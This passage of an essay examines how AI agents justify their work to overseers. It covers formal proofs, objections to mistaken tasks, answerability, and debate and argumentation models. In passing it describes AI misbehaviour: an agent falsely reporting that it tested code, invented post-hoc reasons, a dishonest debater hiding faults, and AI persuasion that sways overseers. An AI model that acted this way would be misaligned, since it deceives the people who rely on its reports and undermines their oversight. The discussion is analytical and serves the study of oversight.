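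If each family had one main result, about 216 results would lack a Lean proof. Checking them by hand, at 40 hours each, would take an expert more than four years of full-time work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments "is hard to establish without expert review".

Even a machine-checked proof guarantees less than people may assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean verifies the formal proof, not the written argument that comes with it. In one example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the check succeeded even though the written argument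 was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is proved differently. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the Lean proof's formal statement matches the original problem, a mathematician can rely on it to establish that the theorem is true, but has to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

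The engineer would face the same limit with a proof about her invoice code. A computer could confirm that the code meets a specification, but she would still have to read the specification to see whether it describes what she wants. Suppose two thirds of faults are coding mistakes and one third come from a wrong specification. A proof would rule out coding mistakes and raise her confidence from 0.7 to 0.9. Reading all the code had the same effect, but it took an hour, while the proof might take only a few minutes of her time.

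The checking rule represents this as a lower k and a higher d. The anti-monitoring measure does worse because it counts easier checking as greater trust, as it did with Claire's monitoring software.

A proof reduces the need for trust only for people who can see it. In October OpenAI also announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases it, everyone else can judge the result only by how much they trust OpenAI, its model and the committee.

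### Objections that change the task

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to apply a new tax rate to all of this year's invoices. The agent replies that half of them date from before the rate changed, so customers would be overcharged. The engineer had expected to gain $200 if the agent succeeded, but now sees that she would lose $3,000 in refunds and complaints. The reply does not affect the probability that the agent can do what she asked, which might still be 0.95.

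The models cannot represent this as they stand, because the overseer sets G and L before the agent starts. In a simple record of completed tasks, the objection would even count against the agent. Suppose 5% of her instructions contain a mistake like this. One agent completes 98% of its tasks, including nearly all the mistaken ones. Another objects to 80% of the mistaken ones and completes 94% of its tasks. This second agent has the worse record, but it saves her an average of 0.04 × $3,000 = $120 per task.

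In this example the repair is straightforward. The engineer always wanted correct invoices, and she could have listed "my instruction is mistaken" as a possibility when she estimated G. She then learns from the objection which possibility is actual, so the objection is ordinary information about the gain.

The repair is harder if the problem had never occurred to the engineer. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, developed a theory of how people should change their probabilities when they become aware of something new. The possibilities they already knew about keep their relative likelihoods. If the engineer gave success 0.9 and failure 0.1, and now gives the new possibility 0.2, the other two become 0.72 and 0.08. The theory does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so she still has to judge how serious the objection is.

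Other objections concern what she ought to want. Suppose she asks for code that charges a late fee as soon as the law allows, and the agent points out that most of the customers who would pay it receive their wages two days later. This fact matters to her decision only if she comes to think that such a fee would be unfair. Sometimes the best description will be that she cared about fairness all along and has discovered her true G. But then G is whatever she would value after hearing every good objection, so she cannot estimate it before she has heard them.

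An overseer who lets an agent change her aims also risks having them changed by a bad argument. Among people who initially opposed a policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. Fixing G and L in advance protects the overseer from this kind of influence but also deprives her of the benefit of good objections.

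### Owing someone a justification

Suppose the agent also settles customers' disputes about their invoices, and is right 99% of the time. A customer whose complaint it has rejected asks why. The engineer could truthfully answer that the agent is right 99% of the time. This gives the customer good evidence that the decision was correct, but it does not tell her what counted against her complaint, and she cannot find out whether the agent got her case wrong.

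Many people think that she is owed more than this. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations of the decisions that affect them so that they can protect their interests by adjusting their behaviour to the rules and contesting mistakes. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who makes a final decision based on an AI system's recommendation often cannot be properly responsible for it unless an explanation of the recommendation is available to her. They add that explanations in terms of reasons suit this purpose especially well. On their view, an engineer who upholds the agent's decision without knowing the reasons behind it is poorly placed to answer for it.

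To be answerable in this sense is to be open to a demand to justify what one did, and bound to respond. The assurance view in the philosophy of testimony is a closely related idea. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran 2005) contrasts telling someone something with showing them evidence such as a photograph. A photograph is evidence whatever the photographer intends, but someone who tells us something takes responsibility for its truth. Moran thinks this gives us a different kind of reason to believe him than evidence does. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes telling as an invitation that the listener can accept or decline.

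If a contractor tells an engineer that he has tested his code on foreign invoices when he hasn't, she can demand an explanation from him. A coding agent can make the same claim, but it is doubtful that anyone has then taken responsibility for its truth. If no one has, she should treat the claim like a green light on a control panel, and rely on it only as far as the agent's past accuracy justifies. The company that sells the agent could change this by guaranteeing the agent's reports, and the assurance would then come from the company.

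Jennifer Lackey objects that assurance adds nothing to the reasons for belief. A colleague who overhears the contractor telling the engineer that he tested the code has received no assurance from him, yet she has as good a reason as the engineer to believe it. This is a strong objection to assurance as a source of knowledge. But assurance does give the engineer a complaint against the contractor if the statement is false, whereas the colleague has only been misinformed.

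The listener's reasons matter too. Keren, in *Knowledge on Affective Trust*, notes that the players' payoffs in the trust game depend only on what they choose, not on why. But a listener who wants knowledge gets it only if it was reasonable for her to trust the speaker. Suppose the engineer believes the contractor because of his pleasant voice, and the code happens to work. She gains the same $200 as someone who believed him because of his record, but when an auditor asks why she deployed the code, she has no adequate answer.

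### The reductionist reply

A reductionist can argue that the models need more detail but no new kind of quantity, because information or incentives can explain every effect of a stated reason.

| What the reason does | How the reductionist represents it |
|---|---|
| It supports the claim that the work is right | A change in p |
| It lets the overseer verify the work easily | A lower k and a higher d |
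| It shows her that the task was a mistake | A better estimate of G and L |
| It justifies a decision to someone affected | Fewer uncorrected errors, and a penalty for decisions nobody can defend |

Explaining decisions to customers can be worthwhile in these terms. If the agent settles 1,000 disputes and gets 10 wrong, and explanations help seven of those 10 customers get a $600 error corrected, the explanations prevent $4,200 of losses and, at $2 each, cost $2,000. Having to explain each decision may also make a contractor more careful, as an inspection does, because he risks losing F if he cannot defend a decision. If customers resent decisions without reasons, the engineer can include that resentment in L.

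The reductionist can also argue that anyone who says explanations are owed must still decide how much to give up for them. If a system that gives reasons is right 95% of the time and one that gives none is right 99% of the time, some people will choose the first and some the second, and their choice implies how much accuracy they think an explanation is worth. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between risky options satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can represent them as maximising the expected value of some quantity. On this view, that quantity can include any concern for reasons that affects consistent choices.

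This reply is right about evidence and proofs. It also handles most objections to a task, except those that introduce a possibility the overseer never considered or change what she thinks is worth wanting. Its account of answerability is less convincing. Suppose two companies use agents to settle disputes, with the same error rate. One company gives customers the real reasons for each decision, while the other gives them plausible reasons that its agent made up afterwards. Both groups of customers are equally satisfied and correct the same number of errors. If nobody finds out, the information and incentives are the same, yet the second company's customers asked for a justification and did not get one.

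The reductionist can produce the right choices by adding a term for honest justification to the engineer's utility function, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's result suggests that some such term exists. But before the engineer could give the term a value, she would have to decide what a justification requires and to whom she owes it. The term also leaves out the customer's say in the matter. The customer can accept $50 and drop her request for reasons, but the engineer cannot decide for her that $50 is enough. A model that included the rule "explain unless the customer waives the explanation" would get these cases right because someone had written the obligation into it.

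### Debate and argumentation

In most of the models, the overseer checks the agent's work, but others deal with arguments directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, each trying to win. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If one system falsely claims that all 400 lines of the invoice code are right, the other only has to point to one bad line, and the judge only has to read that line. They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle a much larger class of questions than she could by checking a single proof.

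Debate can make explanations better evidence that work is correct. In the opening example, explanations of faulty work passed the engineer's review 60% of the time. Suppose an opponent finds the fault in 70% of these cases, and the engineer recognises the fault in 90% of those. Explanations of faulty work then pass only 22% of the time. If misleading objections also reduce the pass rate for correct work from 95% to 85%, her confidence that work is correct after it passes is about 0.97 instead of 0.93.

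These gains depend on the opponent finding the fault and the judge recognising it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the first difficulty. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one in any reasonable time. The paper gives new rules under which the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent, if further assumptions about the argument's stability hold. On the second difficulty, Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners could hardly detect inaccurate claims, though nobody was arguing the other side. The AI systems lost their advantage over people when their messages had to be short and slow, so a limit on length might be a sensible rule for debates.

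Debate improves p and reduces the effort of checking, so it helps with functions of reason-giving that the models can already represent. Its usual form also sets the question in advance. The debaters argue about whether the code applies the new tax rate correctly. Unless the judge has asked whether the task was a good idea, neither gains by pointing out that the new rate should not apply to the old invoices.

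Models of argumentation are better suited to such objections. Dung (1995), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments*, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. In the simplest version, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. Suppose these arguments concern the new code:

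- A: "Deploy it, because it passes the tests."
- B: "The tests do not cover foreign invoices", which attacks A.
- C: "All our customers are domestic", which attacks B.

Nothing attacks C, so one accepts it, rejects B and accepts A. If someone then adds D, "Two foreign customers joined yesterday", one accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A. The model records why the decision changed, which a drop in p from 0.9 to 0.6 would not show. It can also include an argument that the task itself is a mistake, as another attack on A. But the model takes the arguments and attacks as given, so the engineer cannot use it to check whether two foreign customers joined yesterday. This simple version also has no degrees of confidence.

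The nearest formal counterpart to answerability comes from models of dialogue. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) describes models that record each speaker's commitments. If another participant challenges a claim, the speaker must defend or withdraw it. An engineer could impose a similar rule on a coding agent, requiring it to support or retract any claim she questioned. The agent would then have a written obligation to respond, which she could enforce. However, the rule protects only participants in the dialogue, and customers whose complaints the agent has rejected are not participants unless someone gives them the right to challenge the decision.
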